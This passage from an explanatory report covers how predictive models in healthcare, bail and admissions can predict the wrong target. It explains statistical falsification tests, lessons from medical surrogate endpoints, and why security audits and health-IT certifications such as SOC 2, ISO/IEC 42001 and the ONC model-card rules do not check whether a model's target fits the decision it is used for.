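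- The last was meant to choose the best treatment for lower back pain. It predicted which treatment patients had been referred to, and nobody had recorded whether the treatment helped.

All three teams discussed the problem in their papers. They continued because the model could still serve another purpose, such as saving staff time or showing that a new source of data improved predictions. These can be good reasons to publish research, but they don't make a model fit for use with patients. The teams were also less candid in their summaries than in the full papers. For instance, the abstract of the back pain paper still referred to "suggesting optimal treatments".

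Ten papers are too few to show how common this is, as Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge. They also relied on what each paper disclosed, so the other seven models may have had unreported problems. The findings suggest that asking developers whether they know of any flaws in the target isn't enough. A reviewer should read the limitations as well as the abstract, and agree with the developers in advance on what would stop the project.

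### Decisions that may not suit prediction

Wang and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer. They use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person on the basis of the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight influential ones, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child welfare. They argue that such a system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws:

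- good predictions may not lead to good decisions;
- the target may not match the construct;
- the people in the training data may differ from those the system will judge;
- many events in people's lives are hard to predict at all;
- performance may differ between groups in ways that technical fixes don't solve;
- people may have no real way to contest a decision;
- people may change their behaviour to get a better score.

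A better target would directly fix only one of these flaws. The others matter too, partly because they can make a decision hard to contest. A claimant can prove that a payment record is wrong, but it is much harder to prove that she wouldn't have committed fraud next year. Giving her a proper hearing would take up some of the time that the model was supposed to save the organisation.

The eight systems were chosen for their impact, so they can't show how often the flaws occur in ordinary uses, and for some systems the evidence of a particular flaw is only partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues' argument is most convincing where people can lose their liberty, income or privacy because of a prediction. It is weaker where the result is an offer that people can decline, such as a ride to the clinic, because a mistake does less harm and nobody needs to appeal. Wang and colleagues don't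 make this distinction when they put the burden of proof on developers by default, and their eight examples include college support and the health-cost algorithm. All four researchers later wrote with Liu and colleagues about how to connect predictions with useful interventions, which fits their view that a developer can sometimes meet that burden.

### If every target is a proxy

A reviewer who insisted on a perfect target would reject nearly every model. People use proxies too. For example, a receptionist who offers rides only to patients who ask is using confidence, or knowledge of the ride scheme, as a proxy for need.

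A fair test therefore compares the model with the way the organisation decides now. Coston and colleagues ask what a model would add to the tools and information that staff already have. The reviewer should give both methods the same number of places and judge them against the same independent measure. If the clinic's receptionists can name 400 patients of whom more than 98 lack a ride, their list is better than the model's.

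The comparison shouldn't use missed visits, the model's own target. The receptionists, like the judge in the earlier example, have a different goal, so missed visits would be an unfair test of their choices.

Beating the current method isn't always enough. If staff choose badly, even a poor model can beat them. Kernahan and colleagues warn that developers often defend a tool as better than nothing when it saves time without improving decisions, and that such a tool can entrench old standards. The reviewer should also compare the model with simple alternatives that nobody has tried. For example, the clinic could ask every patient at booking, "Do you have a way to get here?" Some would be too embarrassed to say no, and others' plans would change, but the question takes a few seconds, and the answers would reflect the need for a ride more closely than any record of missed visits.

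## What can statistical tests of a proxy show, and what can they not show?

No statistical test can confirm that a model's target matches the ideal one, because nobody has recorded the ideal target. Even the second nurse's notes at the clinic are one person's judgement of need. But a test can rule out a particular way the model might be predicting the wrong thing.

Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence about a measure. *Convergent* evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, such as the link described earlier between child welfare scores and later injuries. *Discriminant* evidence shows that the measure agrees less with measures of things it isn't meant to capture. A maths test should agree with other maths tests more than it agrees with a reading test. If it agrees equally with both, its wordy questions may be measuring reading.

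Coston, whose 2026 paper on discriminant validity supplied the Amazon and St George's examples, turned this second kind of evidence into a formal test.

### How the falsification test works

The reviewer first chooses two proxies to compare: a *permissible* one, which is a recorded outcome that the score may reasonably predict, and an *impermissible* one, which is something the score isn't meant to capture, such as gender. The permissible proxy can be imperfect, but it has to reflect the ideal target better than the impermissible one does.

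The model fails only if its score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible one. Some relationship between the score and the impermissible proxy is acceptable, because if poverty makes people ill, even an excellent measure of health will be related to poverty.

Suppose the clinic suspects that its scores reflect access to care more than illness. The reviewer chooses an emergency hospital stay in the next year as the permissible proxy and private insurance as the impermissible one. Half of the patients have each. The test then has four steps:

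1. Using cases set aside for the purpose, convert the score into a probability for each outcome separately. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits the curve P = 1 / (1 + exp(A × score + B)) with its own A and B for each outcome.
2. For every other patient, calculate a *loss* for each outcome, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the calibrated score gave to what actually happened. A probability of 74% gives a loss of 0.30, and a coin-toss guess gives 0.69. Lower is better.
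3. Subtract one loss from the other for each patient: Δ = loss for the impermissible proxy − loss for the permissible proxy.
4. Test the null hypothesis E[Δ] ≤ 0, meaning that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well, against the alternative E[Δ] > 0.

Here are invented losses for six patients.

| Patient | Loss for hospital stay | Loss for insurance | Difference (Δ) | Rank by size |
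|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 | 4 |

Coston recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test because it doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. The test adds the ranks of the positive differences and subtracts those of the negative ones, which here gives 18 − 3 = 15. If each sign were a coin toss, a total at least this high would occur in 5 of the 64 possible combinations of signs, so the p-value is 0.078. That is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the model doesn't pass, although it predicted hospital stays better for five of the six patients. With twelve patients showing the same pattern, the p-value would fall below 0.02 and the model would pass.

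When there are several permissible proxies, the reviewer ranks each person's losses, with 1 for the lowest. If a student's losses are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.55 for three permissible proxies and 0.60 for the impermissible one, the impermissible proxy ranks fourth. The null hypothesis is now that the losses are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels within each person would make no systematic difference. With M permissible proxies, the impermissible one would then have an average rank of (M + 2) / 2, or 2.5 here. A computer shuffles each person's labels many times, and the model passes if the impermissible proxy's average rank in these shuffles is rarely as high as its real one.

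A reviewer who tests several models or several impermissible proxies is more likely to see one pass by chance. Coston therefore uses Holm's correction, which sets the strictest limit for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. The reviewer has to list every model before starting, because adjusting a model until it passes would make a chance pass more likely again.

### A law-school model that passed for gender but not for race

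Coston applied the test to data on US law-school applicants. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall law-school grades and passing the bar exam, which is required to practise law. The impermissible ones were gender and race, which the data record only as white or non-white.

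The model passed the test for gender (p ≈ 0), which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of applicants and the best predicted for only 2.4%. Under the null hypothesis, each rank would be expected for 25% of applicants. The model failed the test for race (p ≈ 1), which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of applicants.

Coston then tried LAFTR, which trains a second model, the adversary, to predict race from the main model's internal representation of each applicant, while training the main model to make those predictions fail. The resulting model still didn't pass the test for race (p ≈ 1). It would have seemed to pass on simple correlations alone, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race and between 0.14 and 0.21 with the three measures of success.

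The race results look worse than they are, because the test makes very common or very rare outcomes look easier to predict. About 93% of the applicants were white. Once calibrated, a score with no information would give every applicant a 93% chance of being white. Its loss in predicting race would be 0.07 for each white applicant, compared with 0.69 in predicting an evenly split outcome such as above-median grades. The score would therefore appear to predict race better than grades for 93% of applicants, and it would fail the test.

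Coston argues that calibrating to each outcome separately prevents such distortions. It does fix one of them. Raw scores centred on 50% look like poor predictions of race even when they contain a lot of information about it, so without calibration both the original model and the one trained to hide race would have passed. But calibration doesn't make a common outcome as hard to predict as an evenly split one. Another check in the paper used high family income as the impermissible proxy. About 92% of applicants did not have high incomes. The score was barely better than guessing at picking out those who did, yet its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases.

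Coston also reports the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is.

| Outcome | AUC, original model | AUC, model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
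| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The original model separated applicants by race better than by any measure of success, so the concern about it is justified. Training the model to hide race removed much of the problem, which one would not expect from the test result alone, but it also made the model worse at predicting who would pass the bar. The new scores still carry about as much information about race as about success.

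A reviewer can avoid the distortion by choosing outcomes that are equally common. For the health-cost algorithm, the permissible proxy could be whether a patient is in the top tenth for number of chronic conditions, and the impermissible one whether the patient is in the top tenth for costs. This comparison would also directly test the suspicion that the score follows spending more closely than illness.

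### Re-arrest, youth and the limits of the test

Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, the commercial risk score for the Florida defendants whose data appeared earlier. Simple models based on age and past offences predict re-arrest about as well as complex ones, so the scores may do little more than pick out young people. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black.

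The scores did not pass the test for either age or race. For age, the p-value was about 1, but the distortion described above probably explains much of that result, because being under 25 is much rarer in these data than re-arrest. The AUCs were 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for youth and 0.68 for race, which are too close to settle the matter by eye.

The p-value for race was 0.0255. Because Coston tested two hypotheses, one for race and one for age, Holm's correction set the limit for the smaller p-value at 0.025, and the scores narrowly failed. If Coston had tested only race, the limit would have been 0.05 and the scores would have passed. A result that depends on whether the reviewer also tested age is weak evidence either way.

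Passing the test would have been weak evidence that re-arrest was a suitable target. The test assumes that re-arrest is a permissible proxy for reoffending, and the earlier evidence on policing gives reason to doubt that. A model can predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. Coston makes this point and says she used re-arrest only to illustrate the method. The data also leave out defendants whom judges detained, although courts would use the scores for them too.

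The test can also miss errors that affect one group more than another. Black patients made up about 12% of the health-cost sample and 18% of the patients with the highest scores, so the scores contained little information about race and far more about illness. If the reviewer had chosen equally common outcomes, or otherwise adjusted for how common they were, the algorithm would probably have passed the test for race. Yet Black patients at the cut-off were sicker than white patients with the same score, which a reviewer can see only by charting need against score.

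### Why an inconclusive result isn't a failure

Coston labels any result other than a pass "inconclusive". The test limits the chance of passing a faulty model, usually to 5%, but not the chance of failing to pass a good one.

Suppose reviewers test 100 models, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. The test passes one faulty model and, because the samples are small, only 40 of the sound ones. The other 59 results are inconclusive, and 40 of them, about two-thirds, come from sound models. Of the 41 models that passed, only one is faulty.

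Cancer screening trials sometimes count advanced cancers instead of deaths because advanced cancers are more common and appear sooner. In the simulations in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, trials had on average a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancer but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. A trial that finds fewer advanced cancers but no clear fall in deaths may have been too small, so it doesn't prove that advanced cancer is a poor stand-in for death. Some people drew that conclusion from a large British trial of ovarian cancer screening.

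If a test is inconclusive, Coston recommends collecting more data first. If it is still inconclusive with a large sample, the reviewer should reconsider the choice of target and whether the task suits prediction at all. For a high-stakes decision, the organisation shouldn't use the model in the meantime just because nobody has proved it faulty.

### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

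Medical researchers have studied proxies for longer than model reviewers have. To test whether a drug saves lives, they may have to follow thousands of patients for years, so they often use something they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and call it a *surrogate endpoint*.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate should give a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true outcome: if the treatment makes no difference to one, it should make no difference to the other. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, his two main criteria are roughly

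- P(T | S) ≠ P(T), meaning that the surrogate helps to predict the true outcome;
- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), meaning that once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing.

(His own version uses the rate of events over time and the surrogate's whole history. It also excludes the case where a treatment changes the surrogate in ways that exactly cancel out.)

The second criterion requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the true outcome, so whether it holds depends on the treatment. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Researchers can test the criterion with data on both the surrogate and the true outcome, but Prentice thought they would usually need a biological argument as well. He was "somewhat pessimistic"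 about how often surrogates would qualify.

A well-known failure came to light the same year. After a heart attack, people often develop extra heartbeats, and those who do are almost four times as likely to die of heart problems. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs that did this, for patients with severe rhythm problems, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, according to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996).

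The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, then tested the drugs in heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment had already improved the surrogate in every randomized patient. After ten months on average, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

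*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors have also sometimes applied this result too widely, extending it from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Why correlation with the true outcome is not enough

The extra heartbeats did predict death. Fleming and DeMets sum up the mistake as "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and describe several ways a surrogate can fail. It may be a sign of the disease without contributing to the harm the disease does. The disease may also do harm in ways the surrogate doesn't reflect. The most important problem, in their view, is that a treatment can have effects of its own, unrelated to the disease.

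A doctor who knows only that a treatment lowers cholesterol can't tell whether it saves lives, because the effect on deaths varies by treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 50 trials of diets, hormones and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, another drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

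*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that even a perfect correlation within each group of a trial can mislead. Suppose bowel cancer develops only from polyps, small growths in the bowel, and a trial uses polyps as its surrogate.

| | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| People with polyps | 40% | 30% |
| Of these, share who develop cancer | 10% | 20% |
| People who develop cancer | 4% | 6% |

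In this invented example, the drug prevents many harmless polyps but makes the dangerous ones worse. A trial that counted polyps would make the drug look successful. The drug would also look successful if it prevented only harmless polyps, even though the cancer rate would stay at 4%.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether patients with better surrogate results also have better true outcomes, which any suitable set of patient records can answer. The second is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the true outcome more, which takes a collection of randomised trials to answer.

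One proxy used in breast cancer trials predicts individual patients' outcomes better than it predicts treatments' effects on those outcomes. The proxy is whether the surgeon finds no remaining cancer in patients who received drugs before surgery. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer had less than half the rate of relapse and similar events seen in the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But differences between treatments in how often they cleared the cancer explained only 3% of the differences in their effects on those later events (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). One possible reason is that patients who are healthier to begin with do better on both measures. Another is that doctors give more aggressive treatment after surgery to patients whose cancer remains, which narrows the gap in later events.

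The trials differed a lot in what they compared, so the 3% may understate how well the surrogate works for some treatments. Other surrogates do much better. In 8 trials of a targeted treatment given after breast cancer surgery, effects on survival without relapse explained 85% of the differences in effects on overall survival.

A good test result can also go out of date. In an analysis of 10 trials in advanced bowel cancer, treatment effects on how long patients lived without their disease getting worse explained 98% of the differences in effects on overall survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients had gained more treatment options once their disease got worse, and that those treatments also affected how long they lived.

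### Which lessons apply to models

A model reviewer can use a version of Prentice's second criterion without running a trial. Replace the treatment with a person's group G, the surrogate with the actual target Y, and the true outcome with the ideal target Y*:

P(Y* | Y, G) = P(Y* | Y)

Once we know someone's recorded outcome, knowing their group should give us no further information about their need. Medical cost fails this check because Black patients with the same costs as white patients tend to be sicker. The reviewer needs a reference outcome for a sample of people from each group, but doesn't need a model or its scores, so the check can be done before anyone builds a model. The check is unreliable if the reference outcome is a poor measure of need.

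The distinction Buyse and colleagues draw matters for models too, because organisations use a recorded outcome in two ways. To identify the patients at greatest risk, the clinic needs to know how well the outcome tracks need from one patient to the next, which it can check with ordinary records and a reference outcome. This use doesn't depend on how treatment affects the recorded outcome, so the outcome can be a useful target for choosing patients even if it would make a poor endpoint in a trial.

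To judge whether its programme works, the clinic needs to know whether improving the recorded outcome also improves what the clinic cares about. Neither bills nor missed appointments would be a good measure, because extra care can raise bills, and phone calls can turn missed appointments into cancellations.

Evidence on that question is hard to get. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) say that researchers need a thorough understanding of how the disease and treatment work and a combined analysis of completed trials. They add that a surrogate that works for one drug may not work for another, even in the same class. The analyses that Buyse and colleagues describe each drew on 8 to 22 trials, and most of these analyses covered many thousands of patients. Few organisations that use predictive models have run even one trial of what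 they do with the scores.

The clinic could still test whether its phone calls work, without a surrogate, by running a single trial and counting the visits that patients attend. That trial wouldn't show that missed appointments are a good surrogate for other programmes, such as free rides.

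## Why do security audits and product certifications not test the target?

Many organisations that buy predictive models never check the target themselves. In 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they used commercial decision tools. A letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) to the US health department reports that many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally couldn't see how vendors had built their models.

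Vendors often support such assurances with audit reports and certificates from outside assessors. The developer of the health-cost algorithm could pass almost all of the common reviews if its software were secure, its documents were in order, its managers followed their procedures, and its cost forecasts were accurate. The algorithm would still rank patients by predicted cost instead of their need for care.

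| Review | What the assessor receives | What the assessor checks | What a pass means | Where the target could come up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | System description, records of controls | Whether the controls work | The controls meet the chosen criteria | The vendor's statement of the system's purpose |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Security risk assessment, policies, records | How the organisation manages security | Its security management meets the standard | Only in a risk assessment that goes beyond security |
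| HITRUST AI security | Evidence for each required safeguard | Whether the safeguards are in place | The system is protected against known threats | A separate assessment of AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI policies, risk and impact assessments | How the organisation manages AI | Its AI management meets the standard | The impact assessment |
| US health-IT certification | A demonstration of the software | Whether required functions work | The software has those functions | The description of a tool's output, until December 28, 2026 |
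| FDA review | Intended use, design, test results | Evidence for that use | The device may be sold for that use | The outcome used in testing |

### Security audits

SOC 2 is an audit of a company that handles other organisations' data. An independent accountant carries it out using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes its system and states in writing that its controls meet the criteria. The accountant then checks evidence such as access records and approvals of software changes. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The result is an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate, although vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

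Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity sounds the most relevant to a predictive model. The AICPA defines it as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized to meet the entity's objectives".

For the health-cost algorithm, the accountant might check that every bill a hospital sends reaches the model, that only an approved version produces scores, and that each score goes into the right patient's file. If a fault dropped all the bills from March, this audit could catch it. But "accurate" here means that the system does what its specification requires, so a correctly calculated forecast of cost passes even if it reflects need poorly. Similarly, a "valid" record, to an accountant, is broadly one that reflects something that really happened, which has little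 to do with construct validity.

The "entity" is the vendor, so the objectives are the vendor's too. But the AICPA's explanation says that processing integrity concerns whether a system achieves the purpose it exists for, and a determined accountant could use this to ask about the target. If the vendor describes the purpose as forecasting next year's costs, the accountant has no grounds to question a cost target. But if the vendor promises to find the patients with the greatest health needs, the accountant could ask for evidence that the scores track need, though they would probably need a medical specialist to judge that evidence.

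SOC 2 reports also list things the vendor expects its customers to do, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. A vendor could add that customers must check whether the score suits their decision. But the accountant audits the vendor, so the report wouldn't show whether any hospital had made that check.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation decides which of its activities the certificate will cover, assesses the security risks, and states which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses. Auditors from an independent certification body read these documents, interview staff and sample records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

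The standard covers risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If an attacker altered patients' bills before the developer trained the model, that would be a loss of integrity. But a bill that is low because the patient couldn't get an appointment is still a correct record of what the hospital charged. A security team could therefore assess every risk the standard covers without finding the problem with the target.

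HITRUST, a private American organisation, runs a certification scheme common in healthcare. An approved assessor tests a company's safeguards against a detailed list, and HITRUST reviews the results before issuing a certificate. In 2024 it added a certification for the security of AI systems, with up to 44 further requirements. These address threats such as "poisoning", in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. Genuine bills were enough to bias the health-cost algorithm, without any attack.

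HITRUST also offers an AI risk management assessment, which leads to a report instead of a certificate. It covers a wider range of risks, so an assessor could raise the choice of prediction target as a concern. A buyer who sees only "HITRUST certified for AI" on a vendor's website can't tell whether an assessor raised it.

These audits still matter when checking a target, because a chart of need against score is useless if the records behind it are incomplete or have been tampered with. But a network security expert can't reasonably be expected to decide what counts as health need, and it is a mistake to treat an audit's result as evidence about whether the target fits the decision, because the audit didn't test that.

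### ISO/IEC 42001 and the impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI as a whole. It requires an organisation to set a policy and objectives for AI, assess the risks, choose controls and keep improving them. Certification bodies audit this management system. They don't certify that a particular model is accurate or fair.

Of the standards an organisation can be certified against, this one comes closest to covering the target, because it requires an *AI system impact assessment*. The organisation must consider how a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society, taking into account the setting in which people will use it. The standard's reference controls also cover data quality, system requirements and intended use.

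Suppose the developer of the health-cost algorithm carries out an impact assessment. A good assessor would note that hospitals will use predicted cost to choose patients for extra care, and that people who struggle to get care will have low costs. The assessor would then propose another target or restrict the use. The 2019 study is so well known that a competent assessor of a similar model today should notice this problem, but an assessor looking at a less familiar proxy would have no famous study to prompt the question.

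A poor impact assessment might consider privacy, cyberattacks and accuracy for each age group, but not the choice of target. The auditor would check that the organisation has a suitable process, followed it and kept records. An experienced auditor might spot the omission, but the standard doesn't require anyone to compare the score with an independent measure of need, nor does it set a result that the model must achieve. It also leaves the developer to define data quality, so a developer could meet its data requirements with bills that are complete and correctly coded.

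It also matters who holds the certificate, because a hospital knows how it uses the scores, while a developer has to imagine it. The standard is open to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, so a hospital could seek certification and assess its own care programme. The assessment would then include the real decision, although the hospital might still not know how the vendor defined the target. Certifying both organisations wouldn't solve this unless they shared what they knew.

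### Medical device review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence about the product itself. A developer has to state the device's intended use, describe the software and submit test results. Depending on the route, the FDA decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for that use, or whether it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. An independent measure of the ideal target is therefore more likely to appear in this review than in the others. For example, developers of software that looks for strokes on brain scans typically compare its results with expert radiologists' readings.

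The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes FDA, published guidance on medical software in 2017. It said developers should show a *valid clinical association* between the software's output and the condition it concerns before they examine how accurately the software produces that output. For a model meant to find patients with complex health needs, the developer would need evidence linking predicted cost to those needs. Even then, reviewers would miss the bias unless they compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. In draft guidance in January 2025, FDA recommended that developers of AI devices report performance for subgroups of patients, which would help only if they measured performance against health rather than cost.

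If the developer said the algorithm was intended to forecast costs, testing it against later bills would be appropriate, and it would do well. But FDA would probably never review it, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several types of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers administrative support for healthcare facilities. Its examples include "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness", which closely describes the health-cost algorithm, as well as managing the health of patient populations.

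Congress had sensible reasons to exclude billing software from medical device review, but a cost forecast stops being purely administrative when a hospital uses it to choose which patients get a nurse. FDA could treat a product as a medical device if its maker promotes it for decisions about individual patients' treatment. However, a separate exclusion covers some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for the recommendations themselves.

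### What US health-IT certification required from 2025

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

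Certification mostly checks what software can do. For instance, a developer demonstrates that its software can receive a patient's summary from another hospital, and a testing laboratory and certification body confirm it. The HTI-1 rule, which ONC finalised in late 2023, added a transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls it the first such federal requirement. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supplied with their software. People often called this list a "model card" and compared it to a nutrition label.

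The attributes included the tool's funding, intended use, intended patients, training data, known risks, validation and performance, as well as a description of the value it outputs. For the health-cost algorithm, an accurate description would have been "predicted total medical cost over the coming year". A hospital's purchasing committee that saw this next to an intended use such as "finding patients with complex health needs" might have asked why the two differed.

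But the rule didn't require developers to explain why a target suited a decision. The committee would have learned very little from a vague entry such as "a risk score from 0 to 100." Developers also had to describe the tool's fairness, but they could measure it against the same cost data. ONC set no minimum for validity or fairness and left hospitals to judge the information. The requirement covered only tools that developers supplied as part of their certified software, so a hospital that bought the health-cost algorithm separately might have received no card.

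HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including risks to validity and fairness. This was another opportunity to question the choice of target, but as with ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could follow the process without doing so.

### The HTI-5 rule and the dispute over it

On October 28, 2026, ONC published its final HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which removes both requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the deleted provisions, which cover the source attributes, users' access to them, risk management, and developers' duty to keep reviewing the attributes and risk management. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress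 by GAO, the government's auditor.

The rule does much more than end model cards. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revises seven and keeps 39, including the main ones for privacy and security. ONC originally proposed removing 34. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the cards cost developers.

ONC set out its case against the cards in the proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2025). Part of it was political. ONC had linked HTI-1 to two executive orders by President Biden that President Trump later revoked, and a newer order told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. But ONC also gave practical reasons:

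- Developers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute.
- ONC had expected hospitals to choose better tools, and had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better detection of sepsis alone. It found no published evidence that the cards had improved hospitals' choices.
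- The requirements applied to developers of certified records but not to other technology companies selling similar tools.
- Developers said the requirements were a burden and held back innovation.

ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable.

The complaint about unequal treatment is strong. A hospital needs to know what a tool predicts regardless of who sells it, and ONC lacked the power to impose the same duty on every vendor. The evidence on use is weaker. ONC's source for what clinicians could manage was an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, a trade group for developers of electronic health records. The association had an interest in the outcome, and the cards had existed for less than four months when it wrote the letter. ONC published its proposal within a year of the cards' introduction, and hospitals may take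 longer than that to choose and replace a predictive tool.

The California Department of Justice answered ONC point by point in February 2026. It cited the health-cost study as a reason to keep the cards, and argued that ONC should improve them if hospitals found them hard to use. It also pointed to demand from the industry. In March 2025, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, collected more than 150 responses from its members. About 90% rated transparency important. CHAI also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems that year.

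These figures show that people in the industry say they want the information, but not that anyone used ONC's cards to reject or change a tool. The department's inquiry is similarly limited because it began more than two years before the cards appeared. Some hospitals that complained about secretive vendors may have been describing the problem the cards were supposed to solve.

Critics have a stronger argument about who the cards were for. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule. Some argued that the real readers were the teams that buy, govern and check the safety of a hospital's software. A paragraph about training data is useful to a committee choosing a tool for thousands of patients, even if a doctor on a night shift has no use for it. ONC judged the cards by how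 many clinicians opened them during care, which was a poor target because the committee might read a card only once.

*Nonalgorithmic* reports that, in the final rule, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but held that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. FDA oversight probably wouldn't cover the health-cost algorithm, because the agency would treat it as administrative software. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of ONC's changes but didn't single out the model cards in its first statement.

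The change removes useful information, but there was already no federal check on targets. Even a hospital that read every card had to spot any mismatch between the intended use and the output itself, then find its own evidence of patients' needs.

### Health-AI accreditation

Some newer schemes examine how hospitals use AI, which puts the assessor closer to the decision. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and CHAI published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, safety reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. They said a voluntary certification would follow. In the same month, URAC, another accreditor, introduced a health AI accreditation with separate tracks for developers and for organisations that use their products.

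A scheme like this could catch the problem with the health-cost algorithm. An assessor visiting the hospital could ask how it selects patients for the care programme, learn that it relies on predicted cost, and ask whether anyone had compared patients' scores with their health. Unlike most vendors, the hospital has the diagnoses and laboratory results needed for that comparison.

Whether an assessor asks about a model's prediction target depends on how closely the scheme requires them to examine individual tools. A large hospital may use dozens of predictive models, and an accreditor reviewing its governance will probably sample only a few. If the hospital has a policy of testing each tool on its own patients, the assessor may accept that policy as evidence of good practice. But the hospital could follow the policy faithfully by comparing predicted costs with its own bills, and so validate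 the tool against the wrong target.

An accreditor could close this gap by requiring hospitals to produce, for any model that allocates care, the chart of need against score described earlier. That would cost more than reviewing policies, so it makes sense to require it only for tools that can do serious harm.

### Why the target slips through

Nearly all of these reviews start from the developer's account of what the product is for. This is reasonable, because an assessor can't test a product against every use a customer might invent, but it lets the developer decide what the product is tested against. UnitedHealth could truthfully say its model predicted cost, as designed, and an assessor who tested it against that design would agree. A developer can also write "predicts cost" in the technical documents and "finds high-risk patients" in the sales material, and an assessor who reads only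 the technical documents won't see the contradiction.

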